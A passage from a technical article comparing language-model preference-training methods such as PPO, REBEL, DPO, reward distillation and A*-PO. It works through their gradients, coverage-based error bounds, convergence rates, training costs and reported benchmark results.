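If both responses come from $\pi_t$, the average of this expression is $-4/\eta$ times the gradient of the expected reward. The first step of each round is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step, and a developer who takes only one step per batch is running a policy-gradient method. Later steps on the same batch weaken as the margin approaches its target and reverse if it overshoots, whereas PPO keeps moving a token's probability in the same direction until its probability ratio reaches a fixed limit.

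The KL penalty in preference distillation raises the same issue. The penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, and its gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

This is a policy gradient with the log-ratio as a negative reward. Computing the penalty this way would require fresh responses even if every training pair were fixed. *Beyond RLHF* also lists its labels-only method as needing no reinforcement learning, but on TL;DR that method used fresh responses for its penalty.

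| Method | Fresh responses | Policy-gradient estimator | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLOO | Yes | Yes | No |
| J-BOND | Yes | For part of the loss | No |
| REBEL | Yes | In effect, for the first step on each batch | No |
| Preference distillation, as run on TL;DR | Yes | For the KL penalty | No |
| RAFT | Yes | No | No |
| Value-based calibration | No | No | No |
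| Distillation on fixed pairs (Fisch and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| DPO | No | No | No |

"Without reinforcement learning" is accurate for the last three rows. REBEL is better described as reinforcement learning that uses regression for its updates. It needs no value network or clipping, but developers still have to generate responses during training.

### REBEL's results

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on TL;DR with Pythia models that are small by current standards. The current policy generated both responses in each pair, and GPT-4 was the judge. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last two columns are for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

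| Method | Win rate, 1.4B (%) | Win rate, 2.8B (%) | Reward-model score | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 24.9 | 28.2 | −0.38 | – |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 |

Iterative DPO runs REBEL's loop but keeps only the sign of each score difference. At 2.8 billion parameters, moving from DPO to iterative DPO added 9.4 points, and moving from there to REBEL, which also uses the size of the differences, added another 7.1. At 1.4 billion, the gains were 4.5 and 7.9 points. Fresh responses don't account for all of the gain from DPO to iterative DPO, because DPO learned from human labels and iterative DPO from the reward model's.

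At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO's reward-model score was about as high as the other methods', but its win rate was at least 9 points lower. The DPO model had also moved more than twice as far from the starting model. It was probably producing responses that the reward model overrates.

At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL's win rate was 78.1%, against 77.6% for PPO, 77.9% for RLOO with four samples per prompt and 68.4% for DPO. REBEL, PPO and RLOO are effectively tied, because REBEL's result varied by 1.7 points between runs and the PPO and RLOO figures came from other papers. *Beyond RLHF* could not reproduce REBEL's results with one pass over the prompts, as in the original, and needed about 8.5 passes.

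For general chat, Gao and colleagues also tried a version with larger batches. Each round covered every prompt in UltraFeedback and paired the best of five responses with the worst. They trained DPO on the same pairs REBEL used in its first round, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.10 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
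| DPO | 8.11 | 44.9 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 8.13 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 8.07 | 50.0 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 8.01 | 49.7 | 30.0 |

With the same pairs, REBEL was 3.4 points ahead on AlpacaEval and barely ahead on the other two benchmarks. Further rounds lowered its Arena Hard score by more than 4 points. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training data. Each round used fresh responses but the same prompts.

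The source of the pairs seems to matter more than the loss. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained DPO on UltraFeedback's original pairs and got 28.4% on AlpacaEval, 16.5 points less than with the model's own responses. Some of that gap may have other causes, as they updated only the last four layers. The DPO baseline in *Beyond RLHF* scored 44.7%, so it very likely used the model's own responses too. If so, its high Arena Hard score came from ArmoRM's ranking of the responses rather than from human labels.

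### Measuring coverage

Coverage describes how well the training responses represent those of the policy that developers hope to reach. Gao and colleagues measure it by the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities:

$$C_{\mu\to\pi} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

A small coefficient means that no response is much more common under the policy $\pi$ than in the training data. In the three-response example, the RLHF optimum has a coefficient of 1.96 relative to the reference model, because B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.59. A policy that always answers B has a coefficient of 3.33. If the training data never include C, the coefficient is infinite for any policy that sometimes answers C.

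For language models, these ratios become enormous. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, so the largest log-ratio must be at least as big. PPO ended at a divergence of about 25 from the reference model on TL;DR, and a policy at a divergence of 25 has a coefficient of at least $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

The coefficient appears in REBEL's main guarantee, Theorem 1. Suppose that in every round the regression predicts reward margins with a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ on new pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs. Then, with a suitable $\eta$, at least one of the policies from $T$ rounds, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

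$$S(\pi) - S(\hat\pi) \le K\left(T^{-1/2} + (\epsilon\, C_{\mu\to\pi})^{1/2}\right)$$

for any comparison policy $\pi$, where $S$ is a policy's average score over prompts and responses and $K$ is a constant. The first term halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The second allows for regression errors on responses that are common under $\pi$ and rare in training. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is 0.14 for a coefficient of 1.96 and about 27,000 for a coefficient of 72 billion, leaving constants aside. The theorem is therefore informative only about policies that the base distribution covers well.

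The guarantee concerns the average score, with no KL penalty, and it does not identify which round produced the good policy. It is useful because it requires the regression to be accurate only on average, over the kind of pairs that appear in training. Simpler proofs assume that the regression is exact for every possible response, which no supervised method can guarantee.

The theory also gives a reason for pairing the best of five responses with the worst. Taking the best of five makes top responses up to five times as likely, so the base distribution covers better policies. But the theorem requires the other response in each pair to cover the current policy, and the worst of five does this poorly. A response at the 90th percentile is 2,000 times less likely to be the worst of five than a single random sample. Gao and colleagues accept this because the pairs have larger reward margins, which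 helped in their experiments.

### Error bounds for distillation and RLHF

*Beyond RLHF* uses a less strict measure of coverage, which compares reward errors instead of probabilities. Each policy in a class implies a reward for every response. The coverage coefficient is the smallest number $C$ such that, for every policy in the class, the mean squared error of its implied rewards on the target policy's responses is at most $C$ times the error on the training responses. It can be finite even when some responses never appear in training, provided that no policy in the class is accurate on the training responses and badly wrong on the rest.

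The paper bounds the forward KL divergence from the target model $\pi^*$ to the trained policy. Let $n$ be the number of preference pairs, $N_\Pi$ the number of policies under consideration and $N_R$ the number of reward models. The coverage coefficient is $C_\Pi$ for all policies and $C_R$ for only those that correspond to a reward model. Each bound holds with probability at least about $1-\delta$, and the table omits constants.

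| Theorem | Method | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Labels only | $\dfrac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\dfrac{\ln(N_\Pi/\delta)}{n}$ |
| 6 | Preference distillation | $\dfrac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\dfrac{\ln(N_\Pi/\delta)}{n}$ |
| 14 | Preference distillation on a better model's responses | $\dfrac{C_0\ln(N_\Pi/\delta) + C_R\ln(N_R/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}$ |
| 7 | Reverse KL (RLHF with an entropy bonus) | $\dfrac{\ln(N_\Pi/\delta)}{n} + \dfrac{C_R}{\gamma^2}\cdot\dfrac{\ln(N_R/\delta)}{n}$ |

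The reverse KL method in the last row adds a bonus for varied output to the RLHF objective and trains with PPO. In the row above it, $C_0$ measures how well the better model's responses cover the target.

All four bounds are proportional to $1/n$, so ten times as many preferences reduce each bound to a tenth. According to *Beyond RLHF*, an earlier analysis of offline preference losses by Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) would give a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the same setting, which requires a hundred times as many preferences for the same reduction. The earlier analysis also assumes that the trained policy's loss on the whole population is close to the best possible, whereas the newer proof derives its bound from a finite sample.

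The bounds differ in which term coverage multiplies. Policies distilled on fixed pairs can match every reward margin in the data exactly and still disagree about other responses. $C_\Pi$ limits how harmful this disagreement can be, and it multiplies the term for the whole policy class. The reverse KL objective averages over the policy's own responses. At its minimum for a prompt, the policy matches the distribution implied by the reward model on every response to that prompt, so coverage matters only for training the reward model.

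To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose $\gamma = 1$, $C_\Pi = 100$, $C_R = 5$, and the logarithms for policies and reward models are 1,000 and 50. The bound is then $100{,}000/n$ for distillation and $1{,}250/n$ for reverse KL, so distillation needs 80 times as many preferences for the same guarantee. With responses from a better model and $C_0 = 20$, the bound for distillation falls to $20{,}250/n$.

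These results need strong assumptions. The policies under consideration must include the target model (realizability) and every distribution that a reward model can imply. The proofs also assume that training finds the exact minimum, which is optimistic for PPO. The omitted constants grow exponentially with $R$, the maximum distance between a response's log-probability and the average for its prompt. With $R = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the constant in Theorem 4 is over $10^{36}$. Two summaries of the same post can easily differ by 10 in log-probability, so a developer cannot use the bounds to predict how many comparisons they need.

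A larger upper bound also doesn't prove that a method performs worse. In the TL;DR experiments in *Beyond RLHF*, reverse KL won 73.0% of comparisons at 2.8 billion parameters and 84.0% at 6.9 billion, within one percentage point of preference distillation at both sizes. But distillation used fresh responses in those runs, so they don't test the disadvantage that the theorems describe, which comes from fixed pairs.

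### How fixed pairs let probability escape

Song and colleagues prove a sharper separation between DPO and RLHF. DPO needs the reference model to cover every possible policy (global coverage), whereas RLHF needs it to cover only the policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model (local coverage). When its condition holds, each method's shortfall in the RLHF objective is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of the rewards on the reference model's responses. Global coverage is practically unattainable because there are about $10^{141}$ possible responses of 30 tokens. The least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-141}$, so the coefficient $C$ for a policy that always gives it is at least $10^{141}$.

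Their proof that DPO needs global coverage uses three responses, and the reference model gives only the first two. Suppose the policy's implicit rewards for those two are too low by 0.1. The probabilities of the first two responses then add up to $e^{-0.1/\beta}$, and the rest goes to the third. At $\beta = 1$ the third response gets 10%, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it gets 86%. The KL penalty for this policy is infinite, because the reference model never gives the third response.

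Song and colleagues prove this for DPO and IPO and conjecture that it holds for other offline losses that compare responses. Squared-error distillation has the same weakness, which is why C could take 97% of the probability in the earlier example. In RLHF, the problem would show up as soon as the third response was sampled, because the penalty on that response would be enormous. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy's divergence from the reference model cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. This limit is loose, at 120 for scores between −3 and 3 and $\beta = 0.05$.

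Fresh responses can therefore help even if nobody scores them. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which runs DPO on fixed pairs and uses fresh responses only to compute the KL penalty. On TL;DR with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised DPO's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. The larger model's 50.5% is still well below the 67.4% that Gao and colleagues report for PPO at that size in a similar set-up, so a better penalty seems to explain less than half of the gap between DPO and PPO.

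However, a language model treats responses as related, which can make up for missing data. Song and colleagues describe a model that represents one response as halfway between two others. Suppose all three start with probabilities of one third, and training uses only the middle and third responses, with a reward margin of 1 at $\beta = 1$. Fitting this margin with the smallest change in the weights gives the first response 67%, the middle one 24% and the third 9%. Both training responses become less likely, and most of the probability goes to a response that training never used. This is the right result if quality improves steadily from the third response to the first, but it is the same failure as before if the first response is bad.

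### Where the benefit of fresh responses comes from

A reward model learns preferences only from human comparisons, so scoring new responses with it adds no human judgement. It is therefore puzzling that fresh responses help at all. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF produces the same policy as fitting the comparisons directly if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. With a reference model, the direct fit is DPO.

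In practice, fixed and fresh responses give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR with DPO's loss and the same hyperparameters, changing only the data. The offline runs used the human comparisons. For the online runs, the policy generated 25 responses per prompt, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons paired the best with the worst. The online runs beat the offline runs by 10 to 12 points, whether the reward model and the offline policy had learned from all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. Both kinds of run took the same number of gradient steps, so extra training does not explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference.

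Their preferred explanation is that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A network can learn a simple scoring rule from fewer comparisons than it needs to learn a whole policy. Training against that rule then limits the search to policies that score well under it. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at selecting summaries as larger ones. Separate reward models also predicted held-out human choices better than DPO's implicit reward did.

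They then tested tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. Online training added about 1 point when summaries had only two words, and nothing when the score measured word overlap with a human-written summary. Both results fit their explanation, but neither rules out the others. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible, so fixed data cover them much better. And a reward model that isn't given the human-written summary has little chance of learning how much a new summary overlaps with it.

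Fisch and colleagues found that reward distillation and DPO performed about equally on unbiased preference data, which suggests that a simple reward model is not enough for distillation to beat DPO on fixed responses. Distillation also seems to need responses beyond the original pairs, so that the reward model can add judgements that the labels do not already contain. Mao and colleagues used such responses without fresh sampling, by scoring 8 or 16 per prompt before training, and their method beat DPO.

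### Coverage that improves during training

Kim and colleagues explain why the advantage of fresh responses can grow over several rounds. The first batch comes from the starting model, which covers the target poorly, but training on it moves the policy closer to the target. The second batch then contains more responses that are likely under the target, so it is more informative, and the third is more informative still.

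They prove this for online DPO with a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. If each batch is large enough relative to the coverage coefficient $C$, the total number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Any method restricted to labelled pairs from the starting model needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, the two totals are about $5C$ and $10{,}000C$, again leaving out constants.

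The proof assumes that every new pair gets a label that follows people's true preferences. Distillation normally uses a fixed reward model, so later rounds bring the policy closer to that model's optimum without adding information about what people want. However, a reward model's scores have no random labelling noise, and Kim and colleagues show that this can make distillation converge faster than DPO. In their experiments, online versions of both methods beat the offline versions. Their own distillation algorithms improved steadily from round to round, while existing methods sometimes got worse, as REBEL did on Arena Hard.

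The design of fixed data also matters. In the same linear setting, Kim and colleagues construct a sampler that developers could compute before training. It chooses response pairs that are informative about every feature, and it guarantees convergence in two rounds however poorly the starting model covers the target. Computing it requires listing the possible responses, which can't be done for a language model, so in practice developers have to choose which model generates the responses.

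Which model writes the responses matters even when the responses stay fixed. *CroCo* (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM with DPO, once on its own responses and once on responses from aya-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. With its own responses, EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. The smaller model may have written worse responses, but *CroCo* reports the same effect whichever model supplied the data, and attributes it to who wrote the responses rather than how good they were.

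A model's own responses also show its mistakes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that a fixed set of comparisons can miss failures that appear only when the model generates text itself. Sampling once before training reveals the starting model's mistakes, but finding the mistakes that training introduces requires new samples from the trained policy.

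## Does distillation converge faster than policy-gradient training

According to *Beyond RLHF*, the main benefit of distilling a reward model is that it avoids reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are "typically slow to converge". Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already made the same criticism of policy gradients in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. "Faster" could mean fewer human comparisons, fewer updates to the policy's weights, or less computing time, and a method can improve one of these while worsening another. For example, choosing each training pair from 16 sampled responses makes an update more informative but requires generating eight times as many responses as sampling two.

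Distillation has no advantage in the number of human comparisons it needs. The error bounds in the previous section all shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and the bound for RLHF with an entropy bonus can have much smaller constants than the one for distillation. The claim that distillation converges faster therefore has to be about the number of updates or computing time.

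The argument that distillation converges faster has three premises. First, policy gradients need new responses at every step, and these are slow to generate. Second, policy-gradient estimates are noisy, so they need a value network and clipping. Third, distillation fits a fixed target, and developers can compute the scores once and in parallel. These premises describe PPO and distillation on fixed pairs fairly well, but they don't distinguish PPO from REBEL or from preference distillation on fresh responses.

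### The cost of generating responses

In NVIDIA's PPO test with 70-billion-parameter models, generation took 35.8 of the 53.7 seconds in each step. Removing it would make a step three times as fast. Generation should take a larger share of the time for longer responses, because a model generates tokens one after another but can process all the tokens of a finished response at once.

*Beyond RLHF* reports training times for its TL;DR experiments on four A100 GPUs.

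| Method | Training responses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs | 3 hours |
| Labels only | Fixed pairs, plus fresh responses for the KL penalty | 6 hours |
| PPO | Fresh | 2.5 days |
| Reverse KL | Fresh | 2.5 days |
| REBEL | Fresh | 2.5 days |
| Preference distillation | Fresh | 2.5 days |

These times are approximate, but they contradict the paper's claim about speed. Preference distillation, which the paper lists as needing no reinforcement learning, took as long as PPO.

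DPO was 20 times faster than either, but the cost of generation explains only part of this. DPO made one pass over about 93,000 pairs, so its updates processed 186,000 responses. PPO generated a million responses and trained on each of them four times, so its updates processed 4 million, or 22 times as many. Most of the gap could come from the amount of training. The labels-only method gives a better idea of what generation costs. It used the same pairs as DPO for one pass, added fresh responses and took twice as long. (Its batches were also larger, so even this comparison isn't exact.)

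For summaries of about 50 tokens, generating fresh responses seems to make each update take two or three times as much compute. The rest of the difference depends on how many updates each method needs.

### Noise, baselines and clipping

A policy gradient multiplies each sampled response's score by the gradient of its log-probability. The resulting estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a policy gives two responses with equal probability, one scoring 11 and the other 10. Its only adjustable weight is the log-odds of the first response. The gradient of the average score is 0.25, but a single sample gives an estimate of either 5.5 or −5, so the noise is about 20 times as large as the gradient.

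Subtracting a baseline from the scores fixes this. With a baseline of 10.5, the average score, both samples give exactly 0.25. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that, under suitable conditions, the average score for the prompt is the baseline that minimises the variance of the estimate. PPO trains a value network to predict this average, and that takes substantial computation.

But policy gradients don't need a value network. RLOO uses the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline, and DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) similarly compares each response with the average of a group. REBEL gets the same benefit from its second response. In the example above, half of REBEL's pairs give an estimate of 0.5, and the other half give 0 because both responses are the same. The average is again 0.25, and the noise is no larger than the signal.

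REBEL and PPO both made four passes over each batch in the TL;DR experiments. PPO needs clipping to reuse a batch, whereas REBEL's squared loss stops changing the policy once the policy reaches the loss's target. This difference doesn't let REBEL reuse a batch more than PPO does or take larger steps. PPO limits each token's probability ratio to 1.2, so the log-probability of a 53-token summary can rise by 9.7 before every token reaches the limit. For a pair with a reward margin of 1.52, REBEL's target is a total change of 1.52.

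### The first step is a policy-gradient step

REBEL's first step on each batch follows the policy gradient, and so does that of any squared distillation loss whose pairs come from the policy itself. To see why, write $g(y) = \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, and let $S$ be the policy's average score. At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so the gradient of the distillation loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = -2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\big(g(y) - g(y')\big)\Big].$$

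Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them pair a response's score with its own gradient, and each of these is the policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)\,g(y)] = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla S.$$

The other two pair one response's score with the other's gradient. The responses are independent, so each of these terms is the average score times the average of $g$. That average is zero, because

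$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[g(y)] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

What remains is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = -4\beta\,\nabla S.$$

A step that lowers the distillation loss is therefore the same as one that raises the average score, except for the learning rate. The constant hardly matters in these experiments because they use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients.

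If developers draw new pairs before every step, the identity holds throughout training. Each response's implicit reward is then subtracted from its score, and the same algebra gives $-4\beta$ times the gradient of the full RLHF objective, including the KL penalty. This is why Sun and colleagues found that the squared loss on fresh responses has the same gradient as RLOO.

The KL version of their loss differs only in the reward it uses. Its first step is still a policy gradient, but it raises the average probability of beating another response from the starting policy instead of the average score. This limits the effect of extreme scores.

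Any gain the squared loss has over policy-gradient training must come from reusing responses after the policy has changed, choosing pairs with large margins, or not generating responses at all. Being a regression can't by itself make it converge in fewer steps.

### When scores hardly vary

The identity also means that distillation shares one of the known causes of slow policy-gradient training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that policy gradients make little progress when a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response that the policy is likely to produce. They measure this by the reward variance, which equals half the mean squared reward margin between two independent responses:

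$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Razin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They show that the gradient, which is small at the start, can't grow quickly because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

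At the start of distillation, the expected squared loss on pairs sampled from the policy is exactly twice the reward variance. The loss is therefore small when the policy gradient is weak, but a small loss does not mean the policy is close to the optimum. If a good response has a probability of 0.001 and a score of 1, and every other response scores 0, the reward variance is about 0.001 and the distillation loss about 0.002. But at $\beta = 0.05$, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the good response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so it gives this response almost every time.

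To test the theorem, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained five reward models on its preferences. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the initial policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly but had compressed score differences. They rescaled all the rewards to a common range, then trained the policy against each reward model with RLOO.

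The reward variance was between 0.31 and 0.63 for the five trained reward models and 0.11 for the compressed one. After one pass over the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the others, despite its perfect ranking. For the first couple of passes, some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. The slow progress with the compressed model is more convincing than the correlations, whose exact values mean little because they rest on a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance.

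Developers who distil can choose which responses to train on, which helps when rewards vary little between responses. Gao and colleagues, for example, pair the best of five responses with the worst. If scores follow a normal distribution, the mean squared margin of these pairs is about 3.1 times that of random pairs. Each pair requires generating 2.5 times as many responses, five instead of two, so most of the gain is per update and little of it remains per generated response.

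The normalisation in value-based calibration would also strengthen a weak signal, and it needs no extra generation, but it magnifies noise too.

### Natural policy gradient

A stronger argument for fast convergence applies when training solves the whole regression instead of taking one step on it. Gao and colleagues show that REBEL then multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, which is the same update as in an older method called mirror descent.

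The example with one good response shows why this can take far fewer updates. Suppose the policy's only weight is the log-odds of the good response, whose probability $p$ starts at 0.001. The gradient of the average score is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 at first, so gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 needs about 1,000 steps to raise $p$ to 50%. Mirror descent with $\eta = 1$ adds 1 to the log-odds each round, so it needs only seven rounds.

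Natural policy gradient gives the same result here. It divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weights changes the policy's distribution. In this example the Fisher information is also $p(1-p)$, so dividing by it cancels the factor that makes the ordinary gradient small. Razin and colleagues describe natural policy gradient as a theoretical solution to the flat objective, but it isn't practical for language models because the Fisher information of a model with $P$ weights is a $P \times P$ matrix. At 2.8 billion weights, the matrix has nearly $8 \times 10^{18}$ entries.

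Gao and colleagues approximate each log-probability in REBEL's regression as a linear function of the weights. Solving the resulting least-squares problem exactly, which is a single step of the Gauss–Newton algorithm, gives the natural policy gradient update. REBEL itself runs ordinary gradient descent on the regression, so it never has to compute the Fisher information matrix that the natural policy gradient uses.

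How much of the benefit REBEL keeps depends on how closely each regression fits the margins. A single gradient step gives an ordinary policy-gradient update, while enough steps to fit every margin give a mirror-descent update. Four passes over a batch with a small learning rate fall between the two.

In the example, solving the regression exactly takes fewer updates than the ordinary policy gradient, but it reduces the number of responses the policy has to generate only if the good response is already in a dataset. A regression can't raise the probability of a response that is missing from its data. Without such a dataset, it takes about 1,600 samples on average for the good response to appear once in each of the seven rounds. The policy gradient needs a similar number, with one sample in each of its 1,000 steps.

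### From $1/T$ to $1/\sqrt{T}$

Mirror descent also has a better convergence rate. If every regression is exact for all possible responses, the gap between REBEL's average score and the best policy's shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ rounds. Natural policy gradient has the same rate when each response has its own parameter, and earlier theoretical work proved it faster than the ordinary policy gradient in that setting.

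A regression on finite data is never exact for all responses. When Gao and colleagues allow for errors, their guarantee weakens from $1/T$ to $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus the term for regression error and coverage given in the previous section. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 100 rounds at the $1/T$ rate and 10,000 at the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate.

The constants are not small either. Without any regression error, the proof bounds the gap by

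$$2A\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}},$$

where $N$ is the number of possible responses and $A$ is the largest advantage, meaning the largest difference between a response's score and the policy's average. For 30-token responses, $\ln N$ is about 325. One pass over the TL;DR prompts in batches of 512 gives about 228 rounds, for which the bound is $2.4A$. The gap can't exceed $A$ in any case, so the theorem says nothing about a run of that length. It shows that REBEL converges, and that its guarantee is as strong as those for the best-understood reinforcement learning methods, but not that it will beat PPO in an actual experiment.

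### REBEL's measured speed

Gao and colleagues timed generation and updates for several methods, averaging over 100 batches of 512 TL;DR prompts, with 2.8-billion-parameter models on A6000 GPUs. REBEL took less time and memory than PPO, which also updates a value network, and than RLOO with four responses per prompt. It used about as much of both as iterative DPO and RLOO with two responses per prompt. DPO and REINFORCE used less than all of these, but had lower win rates.

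This order follows from how many responses each method generates and how many networks it updates. The choice of loss matters little, since iterative DPO, RLOO and REBEL take about the same time per batch when each generates two responses. Total training time also depends on how many batches a method needs. *Beyond RLHF* needed 8.5 passes over the prompts to reproduce REBEL's results, or about 1,950 batches instead of 228, which erased any visible lead REBEL had over PPO.

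An experiment on image generation gives more direct evidence about convergence. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to draw 45 common animals, with a reward from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that estimates how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. They compared REBEL with a clipped policy-gradient method without a value network, using the same number of images and updates for each. REBEL's reward rose faster early in training, but both methods ended with similar rewards.

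The settings weaken this result. REBEL's learning rate was three times the policy gradient's (0.0003 versus 0.0001), which could produce a faster start by itself. Each method also had only three runs.

### Advantage-induced policy alignment

Zhu and colleagues had tried a squared loss in 2023, a year before REBEL. Their method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), sets a target for every token. If $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token and $\hat A(s,a)$ its estimated advantage, the loss is the average of

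$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \frac{\hat A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. The tokens come from responses that the latest policy has just generated, so APA does not avoid generation. Its first step is again a multiple of the policy gradient.

APA assumes that the normalising sum is close to 1 instead of cancelling it by comparing pairs. This is reasonable when advantages are small relative to $\lambda$. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, whose scores of 1, 2 and 0 average 1.1, the sum is actually 1.26 at $\lambda = 1$ and 2.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The targets for all three responses are therefore too high, and no policy can meet them.

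Zhu and colleagues tested APA on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dialogues and questions from StackExchange. With the same number of generated responses, APA reached consistently higher reward-model scores than PPO and was less prone to sudden drops in performance during training. It also has one main setting to tune, while PPO has several. These results suggest that APA is more sample-efficient and stable than PPO, but they don't show that it takes less computing time.

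APA's advantage over PPO didn't make it a strong method in general. Gao and colleagues compared a model trained with REBEL to Starling-LM-7B-alpha, a chat model trained with APA, using the same starting model, reward model and prompts. The starting model scored 7.69 on MT-Bench, the APA model 7.43 and the REBEL model 8.06.

### A*-PO and GRPO

The largest measured time savings come from a method that generates fewer responses during training. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, propose A*-PO, which estimates the sum $Z(x)$ instead of cancelling it. They work with

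$$V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Before training, the reference model generates eight responses to each prompt, and their scores give an estimate $\hat V(x)$. This stage involves no gradients, so developers can spread it over many machines and use fast inference software. During training, the current policy then generates just one response per prompt, and the loss is

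$$\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big]\right)^2.$$

A*-PO therefore computes part of its target once and in parallel, but still needs fresh responses. Brantley and colleagues tested it by training versions of Qwen2.5 on 7,500 mathematics problems with four H100 GPUs, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The times in the table include the offline stage. The last two columns show the peak share of GPU memory used and the accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

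| Method | Hours, 1.5B | Hours, 3B | Hours, 7B | Memory (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.8 | 13.6 | 20.5 | 93 | 74.4 |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 18.3 | 20.2 | 78 | 73.2 |
| REBEL | 10.3 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 99 | 74.6 |
| A*-PO | 6.9 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 77 | 76.2 |

At 7 billion parameters, A*-PO took just over half as long as PPO or GRPO. REBEL was 29% faster than PPO at that size but only 5% faster at the two smaller sizes, and it used the most memory because each update processes two responses together. The accuracies are too close to rank the methods, since sampling error alone is about two points on 500 problems.

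GRPO ran with only two responses per prompt here. Developers often use larger groups, which would make it slower still.

The gap in training time was similar for long responses. Brantley and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 5,000 problems, with up to 16,384 tokens of context. A*-PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90, while REBEL ran out of memory. The three methods that finished had average accuracies between 21.0% and 21.6% on four sets of competition problems.

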